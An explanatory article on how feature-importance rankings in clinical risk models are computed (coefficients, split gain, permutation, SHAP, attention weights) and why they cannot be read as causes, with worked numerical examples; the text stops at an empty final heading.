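# Feature-importance rankings in clinical prediction models and what they can say about causes

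## Prediction, association and cause

A feature-importance ranking lists the inputs to a prediction model in order of how much each contributes to the model's output. Medical researchers often publish one alongside a model that estimates patients' risk of a disease. Reading the ranking as a table of causes is usually unsafe, though easy to do because it looks much like a table of risk factors with the worst at the top. The reasons come from older ideas in statistics and epidemiology (the study of disease in populations) about the difference between predicting an outcome and changing it, and have little to do with machine learning itself.

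### Risk models and their data

A clinical risk model takes features of a patient, such as age, a laboratory value, a diagnosis code or a prescription, and returns a probability. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that the patient has a disease now. A prognostic model estimates the chance that the patient will develop it, or suffer some other event, within a set period. Both definitions come from the TRIPOD statement, a reporting standard published in 2015 as *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*. Doctors use the estimates to decide whom to refer for tests, whom to treat and whom to reassure. For instance, *Identify the underlying true model from other models for clinical practice* (2025) notes that British guidance recommends statins for patients whose risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 10% on the QRISK3 model.

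The data come from three main sources. Health records and insurance claims are by-products of care, so they are plentiful but contain only what somebody had a reason to write down or bill for. In a cohort study, researchers recruit people and follow them for years, taking the same measurements from everyone. A survey usually measures the disease and its possible causes once, at the same time, so researchers cannot tell from it which came first. An algorithm then searches any of these data for a rule that brings the predicted risks as close as possible to what happened to the patients. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) point out in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that this step needs no medical knowledge once researchers have chosen the inputs and the outcome.

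Kresnowati, Suhartono and colleagues (2026), in *Web-based Machine Learning Model for Predicting Chronic Kidney Disease*, built a model of this sort from Indonesian insurance data. The data covered 7,581 adults with type 2 diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of kidney disease, of whom 864 (11.4%) later developed it. They trained six algorithms on 80% of the patients and tested them on the remaining 20%. The best algorithm reached an AUC of 0.847.

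An area under the curve (AUC) of 0.847 means that if one patient who developed kidney disease and one who did not are picked at random, the model gives the higher risk to the patient with the disease about 85% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, a model that predicted half of everyone's true risk could still have an excellent AUC. Careful researchers therefore also report calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. A model with a good AUC can also miss many cases. At the cut-off that Kresnowati and colleagues used, their model missed nearly half of the patients with kidney disease. Their published accuracy, precision and recall also imply that about 27% of the test patients had kidney disease, although the paper describes a split that kept the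 proportion at 11.4%, so the figures should be read with some caution.

### What a ranking looks like

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Association of Estimated Pulse Wave Velocity with Chronic Kidney Disease Risk*. They trained models on a US health survey, tested them on a Chinese one, and ranked 21 features by mean absolute SHAP. A SHAP value is the part of the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction that the SHAP method assigns to one feature. Mean absolute SHAP is the average size of these values across many patients, ignoring whether they raise or lower the predicted risk. Here are the first six rows of the ranking and two from further down.

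| Rank | Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimated pulse wave velocity | 0.489 | 16.1% |
| 2 | Uric acid | 0.438 | 14.5% |
| 3 | Diabetes | 0.346 | 11.4% |
| 4 | Age | 0.294 | 9.7% |
| 5 | Hypertension | 0.234 | 7.7% |
| 6 | Systolic blood pressure | 0.147 | 4.9% |
| 9 | Marital status | 0.108 | 3.6% |
| 19 | Smoking | 0.031 | 1.0% |

This ranking averages over the whole population, so it doesn't explain any single patient's result. If it were a list of causes, marital status would matter more than three times as much to the kidneys as smoking does. The table also doesn't show whether each feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. Many papers add a plot of individual SHAP values to show this, but they can still get the direction wrong. Kresnowati and colleagues write in their abstract that advanced age raises the risk of kidney disease, but report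 in their results section that it lowers the predicted risk.

### Three claims from one list

Prescriptions for rapid-acting insulin, which patients inject at mealtimes, were among the strongest predictors in the Indonesian model. This finding can be read as three different claims. The reliance claim is that the model uses the insulin entry and its predictions would get worse without it. The association claim is that patients on insulin develop kidney disease more often than those who are not. The causal claim is that insulin affects the kidneys, so taking a patient off it would change the patient's risk. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

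A model may rely little on a feature that is strongly associated with the outcome if other features carry much of the same information. Suppose the insurance data had also included each patient's average blood sugar and years since diagnosis. The algorithm might then have drawn most of the same information from those two and nearly ignored insulin, which would have ranked lower even though patients on insulin developed kidney disease just as often. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trace a long dispute over SHAP-type methods to this problem of overlapping features. Two versions of the calculation treat such features differently, and they argue that the choice depends on whether the user wants to be faithful to the model or to the data. In their two test cases, one version did better for credit scoring and the other for biological discovery.

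A causal effect is the difference in outcome that would follow from setting a feature to one value rather than another. Hernán and colleagues give the example of comparing the death rate if everyone in a population had received screening for colorectal cancer with the death rate if nobody had. At most one of these situations can occur, so estimating the effect requires more than a record of what happened. Experimenting on a model is also no substitute for experimenting on patients, because changing the insulin entry in a record from "yes" to "no" lowers the computed risk without changing the patient's kidneys. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for dividing a prediction among features, reports that most of them compute associations and yield causal quantities only under assumptions that authors rarely state. The documentation of the SHAP software gives a similar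 warning in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, where Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues write that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal".

Randomised trials give some idea of insulin's causal effect, because they assign treatment by chance, so sicker patients do not collect in one group. *The effect of intensive treatment of diabetes on the development and progression* (1993) reports the results of the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes either to intensive treatment (a pump, or at least three insulin injections a day) or to the usual one or two injections. Over an average of 6.5 years, intensive treatment cut the occurrence of microalbuminuria (a small leak of protein into the urine, an early sign of kidney damage) by 39% and of albuminuria (a heavier leak) by 54%.

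That is the opposite of what a causal reading of the ranking would suggest, but the comparison is limited because both groups took insulin and the Indonesian patients had type 2 diabetes. According to *Nephroprotective Properties of Antidiabetic Drugs* (2023), the main type 2 trial, the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, also found less microalbuminuria under intensive glucose lowering but no significant effect on end-stage kidney disease, and only about 42.5% of its intensive group took insulin. The current British guideline, *Association of British Clinical Diabetologists and UK Kidney Association Joint Clinical Practice* (Karalliedde, McCafferty and colleagues, 2025), finds no firm evidence that insulin reduces the risk of progressive kidney disease. On this evidence, insulin may protect the kidneys slightly or have no effect on them, and there is no sign that it harms them.

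### How a feature can predict without causing

If insulin does not damage kidneys, the most likely reason for its high ranking is a confounder, a common cause of a feature and the outcome that makes them associated even if neither affects the other. Long-standing, poorly controlled diabetes harms the kidneys and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Kresnowati and colleagues attribute their result to this "confounding by indication", in which the risk comes from the reason for the prescription. Their data included no measure of long-term blood sugar, so the prescription was one of the few indicators of severity available to the algorithm.

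Some of the association may also reflect reverse causation, in which the outcome, or its early stage, affects the feature. Failing kidneys make less of the hormone that drives red blood cell production, so kidney disease causes anaemia. Haemoglobin and red cell count accordingly rank high in *Improved CKD classification based on explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). The paper presents this as agreement with clinical knowledge, which is right for diagnosis, since anaemia is a fair sign of the disease. But the ranking is not evidence that treating the anaemia would repair the kidneys.

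Kidney function can also influence which diabetes drugs doctors prescribe. Doctors have traditionally regarded insulin as the safe choice for diabetic patients with kidney injury, according to *Management of diabetes mellitus in individuals with chronic kidney disease* (2016). By contrast, Karalliedde and colleagues advise reducing the dose of metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, as kidney function declines, and generally omitting it when function is very low. In a German cohort of kidney patients, those on metformin had better kidney function, which *Glycaemic control and antidiabetic therapy in patients with diabetes mellitus* (2016) attributes to licensing rules that kept the drug from patients with worse function. An algorithm trained on such records could easily learn to associate metformin with lower risk. Kresnowati and colleagues excluded patients with diagnosed kidney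 disease at the start, which removes the most obvious cases. But they counted prescriptions from up to six months after the starting date, and undiagnosed loss of kidney function may already have influenced the choice of drug.

A real cause can also rank low when the model includes a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome. For example, smoking raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure damages the kidneys, so smoking adds less to the predictions of a model that already includes blood pressure. This may partly explain why smoking ranks 19th in the table above, but smoking was also only slightly more common among the US participants with kidney disease (52%) than among the rest (48%).

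Mediators cause worse problems for anyone who tries to identify causes by putting every available variable into a model. Hernán and colleagues describe studies of smoking in pregnancy and infant death that adjust for birthweight, which smoking lowers. Among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not, so smoking looks protective. An algorithm that selects variables by their associations would select birthweight.

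Selecting patients can produce the same sort of illusion. A collider is a variable affected by two others, and selecting patients by its value creates a spurious association between those two. Old age and kidney disease both put people in hospital, so younger inpatients are more likely to have been admitted because of their kidneys, and old age can look protective. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reproduce this reversal in simulated data. It is impossible to tell from the published analysis whether something similar explains the odd result for age in the Indonesian data.

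Finally, a proxy is a feature that predicts because it stands in for something unmeasured. In the Indonesian model, a diagnosis of disease in the pulp of a tooth lowered the predicted risk of kidney disease, and the authors suspect that it marks patients who look after their health and see professionals regularly. The top feature in the table from Wu and colleagues is a more deliberate proxy. Pulse wave velocity measures the stiffness of the arteries, but the researchers did not have it, so they estimated it from age and blood pressure. In the Chinese survey, each extra metre per second was associated with 43% higher odds of kidney disease before they adjusted for age. After adjustment, the association vanished (an odds ratio of 0.997, where 1 means no association). In the US survey it shrank but remained, at 1.294. A good part of the importance assigned to arterial stiffness therefore reflects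 age, which, unlike blood pressure, cannot be treated.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the standard account of why statistical models for different purposes should differ. Descriptive modelling summarises the patterns in a data set compactly. Predictive modelling uses a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations. Explanatory modelling uses statistical models to test causal hypotheses, and its causal content comes largely from the theory the researcher brings to the data.

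The purposes conflict even when the data are good. For a numerical outcome Y and a fitted model f̂, the expected squared error on a new case splits into three parts:

expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂)

Var(Y) is variation that no model can remove. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form, and Var(f̂) is the error from estimating it on a limited sample. Researchers who want to explain an outcome try to keep bias small so that the model matches the real mechanism, while those who want to predict it care only about the total error and will accept a wrong form if that makes the estimates steadier. Dropping a true cause with a small, hard-to-estimate effect can therefore improve the predictions. Shmueli shows that a wrong model sometimes predicts better than the correct one, so predictive success is poor evidence that a model has found the mechanism.

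Hernán and colleagues use nearly the same division but object to the word "explanation", because a randomised trial can measure an effect that nobody can explain. They prefer "counterfactual prediction", which means predicting what would have happened had the world been different. More importantly, they point out that researchers can score a prediction against what happened, for example with AUC, but have no comparable score for a causal estimate from observational data, even with perfect measurements, because its accuracy depends on assumptions about what causes what.

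"Explainable AI", the usual label for methods such as SHAP, blurs these distinctions. Carriero and colleagues apply Shmueli's scheme to medicine and conclude that these methods are descriptive. The methods summarise patterns that a model learned from its development data, and those patterns depend on which variables were measured and which patients were included. Carriero and colleagues extend the conclusion to simple, fully transparent models, so replacing a black box with a short regression formula would not make the formula's coefficients causal effects.

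### Finding patients and treating them

The difference between prediction and cause matters little to a clinic that only wants to know whom to examine first, but it matters a great deal when someone uses a feature-importance ranking to choose a treatment. Hernán and colleagues give the example of models that predict death in heart failure, where an earlier hospital stay may be a useful predictor, yet nobody would propose to save lives by refusing admission. The mistake is less obvious when the predictor is insulin use, and Carriero and colleagues warn that advising patients to stop their insulin would probably worsen their health.

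A prediction can also mislead a doctor who draws no conclusion about causes from any single feature. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the model correctly gives them a poor outlook. A doctor might then withhold palliative radiotherapy to spare them the burden. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these patients would have benefited most from the treatment. Without it they die even sooner, and a follow-up study would find the model just as accurate as before.

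A clinical prediction model is meant to estimate a probability from features that may or may not be causes. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) make this point in *Precision psychiatry*, replying to one of the articles that dismiss non-causal prediction models altogether because of cases like this, a conclusion they call overstated. A doctor who prescribes a statin because of a QRISK3 score does not need every feature in the score to be a cause of heart disease. The doctor uses the score to choose the patient, and separate evidence shows that statins work. An Indonesian clinic could likewise use insulin prescriptions to decide which diabetic patients should have a urine test for albumin this month, without taking any view on what insulin does to the kidneys.

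## How a population-level ranking is computed

Software produces a feature-importance ranking by giving each feature a score and sorting the scores. Clinical papers mostly use one of four scores: the feature's regression coefficient, the gain from its splits in a tree model, the loss of accuracy after shuffling its values, or the average absolute size of its SHAP values. These scores measure different things, so they can rank the same features of the same model differently.

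Suppose a model estimates a child's risk of obesity as

risk = 0.05 + 0.30B + 0.10M + 0.50R

B is 1 if the child had a high body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) early in life and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the mother had obesity, and R is 1 if the child has a rare genetic condition. B applies to 20% of children, M to 30% and R to 2%, and the three occur independently. The model is also correct, so for example 45% of the children with a predicted risk of 45% develop obesity. The average risk is 15%.

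### Regression coefficients

The coefficients here are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.50. Each is the change in predicted risk when the feature goes from 0 to 1, so sorting by coefficient gives R, B, M. This works only because all three features are yes-or-no variables. Measuring age in years instead of months makes its coefficient twelve times larger without changing the predictions. XGBoost, a widely used program for building prediction models, reports the plain coefficient as the importance score for linear models, so users have to put the features on a common scale themselves.

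The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, describes these standardised coefficients as a straightforward measure of importance in linear models. For a yes-or-no feature that applies to a proportion p of patients, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.40 for B, 0.46 for M and 0.14 for R, which gives standardised coefficients of 0.12, 0.046 and 0.07, so the order is now B, R, M. Unlike the other three scores, coefficients also keep their sign, which shows whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk.

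### Split gain

A decision tree sorts patients into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. At each step the algorithm chooses the question, or split, that makes the resulting groups most uniform in outcome. Random forests average many trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. A feature's gain is the total improvement from all the splits that use it.

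For random forests the improvement is usually a fall in Gini impurity, 2q(1 − q), where q is the proportion of a group with the outcome. Gini impurity is the chance that two patients drawn at random from the group have different outcomes. In the obesity example q is 0.15 for all children, so the impurity is 0.255. Splitting on B gives one group with q = 0.39 and impurity 0.476, and another with q = 0.09 and impurity 0.164. The average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to 0.2262, a gain of 0.0288. The same calculation gives 0.0098 for R and 0.0042 for M. A tree would therefore split on B first, then on R in both branches, then on M in all four. Because the features are independent and their effects are additive, these gains are also the totals for the whole tree, so the ranking is B, R, M.

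Some software counts splits instead. In this tree B has one split, R has two and M has four, so a ranking by split count puts the weakest feature first. The names of these scores also vary. XGBoost's documentation defines "Gain" as a feature's share of the total gain, which would be 67% for B, 23% for R and 10% for M. It calls the split count "Frequency". The documentation of ELI5, a package for inspecting models, defines gain as the average per split and calls the split count "weight". If a paper reports only "XGBoost importance", the score could be any of these.

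Worse, a feature's gain can fall when the model relies on it more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) demonstrates this with two small trees. The first predicts a risk score of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with a quarter of the patients in each of the four combinations. The two symptoms affect the prediction equally, but the tree splits on fever first, and under squared error the gain is 400 for fever and 800 for cough. The second tree relies more on cough, adding 10 points for it whether or not the patient has a fever. This tree splits on cough first, and cough's gain falls to 625 while fever's rises to 800. Gain now ranks cough below fever, whereas permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP both rank cough first in the second tree.

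### Permutation importance

Permutation importance treats the model as a sealed box. The researcher measures its error on a set of patients, preferably ones that played no part in training, then shuffles one feature's values among those patients and leaves everything else in place. The model predicts again from the altered records, and the rise in error is the score. Repeating the shuffle and averaging reduces the effect of luck. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write the score for feature j as

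importance of j = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here Y is the outcome, f the model, X̃ⱼ the shuffled feature, X₋ⱼ all the other features, L the chosen measure of error, and E the average over patients.

With squared error the example needs little work. Shuffling a feature with coefficient w changes a child's prediction by w if the child receives a different value and by nothing otherwise. Two randomly chosen children differ on the feature with probability 2p(1 − p). The model's original errors are uncorrelated with the features, so they cancel out of the difference, and the importance is 2w²p(1 − p):

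- B: 2 × 0.30² × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.0288
- M: 2 × 0.10² × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.0042
- R: 2 × 0.50² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0098

These equal the Gini gains only because the features are independent and their effects add up. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer to divide the error after shuffling by the error before it, so a ratio of 1 means no reliance and 2 means the error doubles. The model's squared error before shuffling is 0.106, so the ratios are 1.27 for B, 1.09 for R and 1.04 for M.

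The ranking also depends on the measure of accuracy. The example model has an AUC of 0.773. Shuffling B lowers it by 0.181, shuffling M by 0.054 and shuffling R by 0.038, so M now ranks above R. Squared error heavily penalises a few very wrong predictions, which shuffling R produces. AUC depends only on how the predictions order the children, and shuffling a condition that affects 2% of them changes that order less. A paper that reports permutation importance without naming the measure of accuracy omits information needed to interpret the ranking.

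### Shapley values

SHAP values come from game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the gains of a joint effort among the people who took part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the version for prediction models SHAP and showed that several existing methods fitted the same scheme. The features take the place of the participants, and the gap between one patient's prediction and the average takes the place of the gains. For a model with n features, which together form the set F, the share of feature i is

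φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ fₓ(S ∪ {i}) − fₓ(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in S, and fₓ(S) is the expected prediction given only the patient's values for the features in S. The sum is equivalent to adding the patient's features one at a time, recording how much the prediction changes when feature i is added, and averaging that change over every possible order. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

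Most models cannot run with missing values, so the software fills in the absent features with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. It can draw these values from all patients or only from those who resemble this patient on the known features. The choice matters when features are correlated.

In the first fever-and-cough tree, the credit each symptom gets depends on which is revealed first. The average score is 20, and a patient with both symptoms scores 80, so there are 60 points to divide. If fever comes first, the expected score rises from 20 to 40, because half of the other patients have a cough. Revealing the cough then raises it to 80, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. If cough comes first, fever gets 40 and cough gets 20. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 30. Lundberg, Erion and Lee asked 34 people recruited online to divide the same 60 points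 as they saw fit, and the most common answer was an equal split.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the analyst has fixed a way of filling in absent features, the Shapley formula is the only additive method with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the shares add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a share of zero.
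- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its share does not fall.

Gain fails the last of these, as the second tree showed.

The number of sets S doubles with every added feature, so calculating the values directly soon becomes impractical. For tree models, Lundberg, Erion and Lee found a faster method that computes the values exactly. With it, a model of 1,000 trees and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, estimates the values from a sample of the sets.

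### Averaging over patients

For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to φ = w(x − x̄), where x is the patient's value and x̄ is the average. A child with a high early BMI gets a SHAP value of 0.30 × (1 − 0.20) = +0.24 for B, and a child without one gets 0.30 × (0 − 0.20) = −0.06. A child with all three features gets 0.24 for B, 0.07 for M and 0.49 for R, and adding these to the average risk of 0.15 gives the predicted risk of 0.95.

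The population-level score for feature i, over N patients, is then

mean absolute SHAP of i = (1/N) Σ |φᵢ|

The ranking averages absolute values because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. For B, 20% of children get +0.24 and 80% get −0.06, which average to zero, while the mean absolute value is 0.096. In general, the mean absolute value is 2|w|p(1 − p), which gives 0.042 for M and 0.020 for R. Here are all the scores.

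| Score | B (20% of children) | M (30%) | R (2%) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | R, B, M |
| Standardised coefficient | 0.12 | 0.046 | 0.07 | B, R, M |
| Gini gain | 0.0288 | 0.0042 | 0.0098 | B, R, M |
| Permutation, squared error | 0.0288 | 0.0042 | 0.0098 | B, R, M |
| Permutation, AUC | 0.181 | 0.054 | 0.038 | B, M, R |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.096 | 0.042 | 0.020 | B, M, R |

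Mean absolute SHAP measures how far a feature moves the model's output. As Ewald and colleagues point out, it doesn't use the patients' true outcomes. Suppose a badly trained version of the obesity model added 0.05 to the risk of every child with an even record number and subtracted 0.05 from the rest. Record number would have a mean absolute SHAP of 0.050 and rank second, above maternal obesity. Its permutation importance in new patients would be zero, because record number doesn't help predict obesity and shuffling it would make the predictions no worse.

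Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, combine the two ideas by using Shapley's formula to divide up predictive accuracy instead of the model's output. They also estimate a feature's value to the best possible model of the population, whereas permutation importance and ordinary SHAP describe whichever model the researcher happened to train. When they applied the method to predicting deaths in intensive care, different algorithms gave similar importance estimates.

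### Why rare features rank low

The genetic condition (R) adds 50 percentage points to a child's risk, more than the other two features combined, but ranks last by mean absolute SHAP because it is rare. Affected children have a SHAP value of +0.49, but they make up only 2% of the population, so they contribute 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.0098 to the average. The other 98% have a value of −0.01 each and contribute another 0.0098. The total score is 2wp(1 − p), where w is the added risk and p is the proportion of children affected. When p is small, this is close to 2wp, so halving the number of affected children roughly halves the score, however dangerous the condition is. R would need to affect about 4.4% of children to match M's score.

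Permutation importance based on squared error gives extra weight to features with large coefficients because it squares the coefficient. R's coefficient is five times M's, which multiplies R's importance relative to M's by 25 under permutation but only by 5 under mean absolute SHAP. But R would rank below M under permutation too if the condition affected fewer than about 0.85% of children.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) argues that the usual bar chart of average importance mixes up the size of an effect with how common it is, and recommends plotting one dot per person for each feature. The paper includes such plots for US survey data on 14,407 people and their deaths over the following two decades. Many medical measurements had small effects on most people and very large ones on a few, which the averages alone would not show. The rare large effects all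 raised the risk of death.

This problem matters in practice when researchers use the averages to discard features. In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) dropped features whose mean absolute SHAP fell below a threshold from a model of falls in 245,614 Scottish patients. Because averages over a whole population can hide factors that matter in a subgroup, they calculated the scores separately for patients with typical low and typical high predicted risks. They cut 58 features to 36 with no significant loss of discrimination (how well the model ranks patients by risk). However, a measure averaged over tens of thousands of test patients would barely change if predictions got worse for a handful with an unusual condition.

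### One feature in three columns

Health records often hold the same fact more than once. A child's early BMI might appear as a measurement, a percentile and a diagnosis code. Suppose the data contain three identical copies of B, and the algorithm gives each a coefficient of 0.10 instead of giving one copy 0.30. Every child's predicted risk stays the same, but the importance scores change.

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Permutation, squared error |
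|---|---|---|
| M | 0.042 | 0.0042 |
| Each copy of B | 0.032 | 0.0032 |
| R | 0.020 | 0.0098 |

Maternal obesity is now the top feature by mean absolute SHAP, and the genetic condition is the top feature by permutation, although the children and the predictions are the same as before. The three SHAP scores add up to the original 0.096. The three permutation scores add up to only 0.0096, a third of the original 0.0288, because shuffling one copy leaves the other two intact. A researcher who knows that the columns belong together can recover the full 0.0288 by shuffling all three at once.

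The algorithm could also have given the whole 0.30 to one copy and none to the other two. The first copy would then score 0.096 and the others would score zero. All these models predict equally well, so Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the range of importance a feature can have across all models that predict about equally well, instead of its score in one of them.

Other scores handle the copies differently. Leave-one-covariate-out retrains the model without a feature and measures how much worse it gets. The retrained model does just as well without one copy of B, so each copy scores zero. Williamson and Feng's method divides the credit equally among identical features. If accuracy is measured by the variance explained, each copy in the example would get 0.0048, just below R's 0.0049. Ewald and colleagues show such disagreement in real data on daily bicycle hire, where permutation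 importance and leave-one-covariate-out rank features such as temperature, season and humidity differently.

### Rankings from neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through several layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions, so no single coefficient or set of splits belongs to a feature. Permutation importance and Kernel SHAP still work because they need only the inputs and outputs. Other methods use the network's internal structure. The simplest uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. For the obesity formula, the gradients are the coefficients, so a ranking by gradient would put R first.

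A gradient describes only small changes around one patient's values and can be close to zero where the network's response has levelled off. Integrated Gradients avoids this by choosing a reference input x′ and adding up the gradients along a straight line from the reference to the patient:

share of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The quantity t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient. DeepLIFT, a related method, also compares the patient with a reference but passes the difference back through the network layer by layer. Lundberg and Lee adapted it into Deep SHAP, which uses the average patient as the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that others use a sample of the training data or a row of zeros. The choice matters because a row of zeros may describe an impossible patient, such as one with a blood pressure of zero. To rank the features, researchers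 average the size of each feature's share over patients, as with SHAP. Some devise a scoring formula for their own network, as the developers of one childhood obesity model did.

### Attention weights and what they explain

Many networks that read clinical notes or sequences of visits contain an attention layer, which gives each word or visit a weight. The network turns each word or visit t into a list of numbers hₜ, calculates weights αₜ that are positive and add up to 1, and makes its prediction from the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ. Because the weights look like importance scores and the network already computes them, researchers often display them as explanations. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a 2025 review of models that combine several kinds of data, found that most studies using explanation methods specific to one type of model relied on attention weights.

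Whether attention weights explain a prediction has been in dispute since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested a common type of network on a range of language tasks, including two that used hospital discharge summaries to recognise diabetes and to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia. If the weights were faithful, meaning that they reflected what drove the prediction, they should agree with other importance measures, and moving them to different words should change the output.

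The weights did poorly on both counts. Their rank correlation with gradient-based importance (0 means no agreement and 1 perfect agreement) averaged between 0.38 and 0.47 on the two medical tasks. In a simpler network that handled each word separately, it was 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the more complex network mixes information from neighbouring words into each hₜ, so a weight on one word is partly a weight on its neighbours. They also shuffled the weights, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. On most tasks such alternatives were easy to find. The main exception was patients whom the network judged diabetic. Their predictions depended heavily on a few telltale words, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

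Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each document, with the rest of the network frozen, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce those weights. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether attention affected performance. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. It made almost no difference on two news-sorting tasks, which they dropped because those tasks couldn't help settle the question.

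Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole rival networks to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. On the diabetes task, the rival was as accurate as the original, with clearly different weights. But a simple model that read each word in isolation reached an F1 score of 0.753 with the original weights and only 0.503 with the rival's, so the original weights had evidently captured real information about which words matter. On the anaemia task, however, the rival's weights did just as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can offer a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to a person, but that researchers looking for the one faithful explanation should hesitate to rely on it.

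In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) looked only at tasks where attention weights agreed well with feature importance. They asked whether showing people the weights improved their trust in the model and their reliance on it, and concluded that attention was not usable as an explanation even for these tasks.

More recent work has mostly stopped treating attention weights as evidence in themselves. *Warranted Attention* (2026) describes a weight as the proportion that the network reads from an item, which is different from how strongly the item supports the prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, concludes that inspecting the weights cannot show whether they drive the output or merely accompany it, and that researchers need to disable parts of the network and observe the effect. *Attention Degradation, Function Token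 Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) applies this approach to language models by shifting 16–24% of the attention and checking whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. The paper still calls the question contested and notes that most of the earlier evidence came from older classification networks.

Averaging attention weights over patients produces a population-level ranking that favours features found in short records. Each patient's weights add up to 1, so the average weight per visit is 0.20 for a patient with five recorded visits and 0.01 for a patient with a hundred. The weights are also never negative, so a diagnosis that lowers the predicted risk can rank as high as one that raises it. Researchers who publish an attention ranking can check it with little computation by shuffling the top features among patients and measuring how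 much accuracy the model loses.

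## What the mathematics allows a ranking to imply

No importance method can recover causes from a fitted model alone, and one feature is enough to prove it. Suppose that half of all patients have some feature X, and that 40% of them have a disease, compared with 20% of the patients without X. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 then have both, 300 have only X, 100 have only the disease and 400 have neither. At least three mechanisms would produce exactly these numbers:

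- X causes the disease. Having X raises a patient's risk from 20% to 40%.
- The disease causes X. Some 30% of patients get the disease for unrelated reasons, and X then develops in two-thirds of them and in three-sevenths of everyone else.
- A hidden factor causes both. Half of all patients carry the factor. X occurs in 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers. The disease occurs in 42.5% of carriers and 17.5% of non-carriers, whether or not they have X.

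In all three cases, the best possible model predicts 0.4 for patients with X and 0.2 for the rest. Any score computed from that model and these patients must therefore also be the same, even though the effect of X differs between the cases.

| Mechanism | Mean absolute SHAP | Permutation, squared error | Risk if everyone had X | Risk if nobody had X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes the disease | 0.10 | 0.02 | 40% | 20% |
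| The disease causes X | 0.10 | 0.02 | 30% | 30% |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0.10 | 0.02 | 30% | 30% |

A larger sample would not distinguish the three mechanisms, because all three produce the same data for the whole population. The mechanisms can also combine. If X lowered every patient's risk by 10 percentage points while the hidden factor raised it by 37.5, the data would again show 40% against 20%, and a protective feature would look dangerous. This could be true of insulin in the Indonesian kidney data, with severe diabetes as the hidden factor.

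*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives a classroom example of the reversed case. Hours of study raise a student's grade, so a teacher can use the grade to estimate how long the student studied. The estimate may be good, but changing the grade would not change how long the student studied.

Measuring X before the disease rules out only that the disease causes X. An early, undiagnosed stage of the disease could still be the hidden factor. In the Indonesian data, for example, unnoticed loss of kidney function could have led to both the insulin prescription and the later diagnosis.

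### Which associations a score can detect

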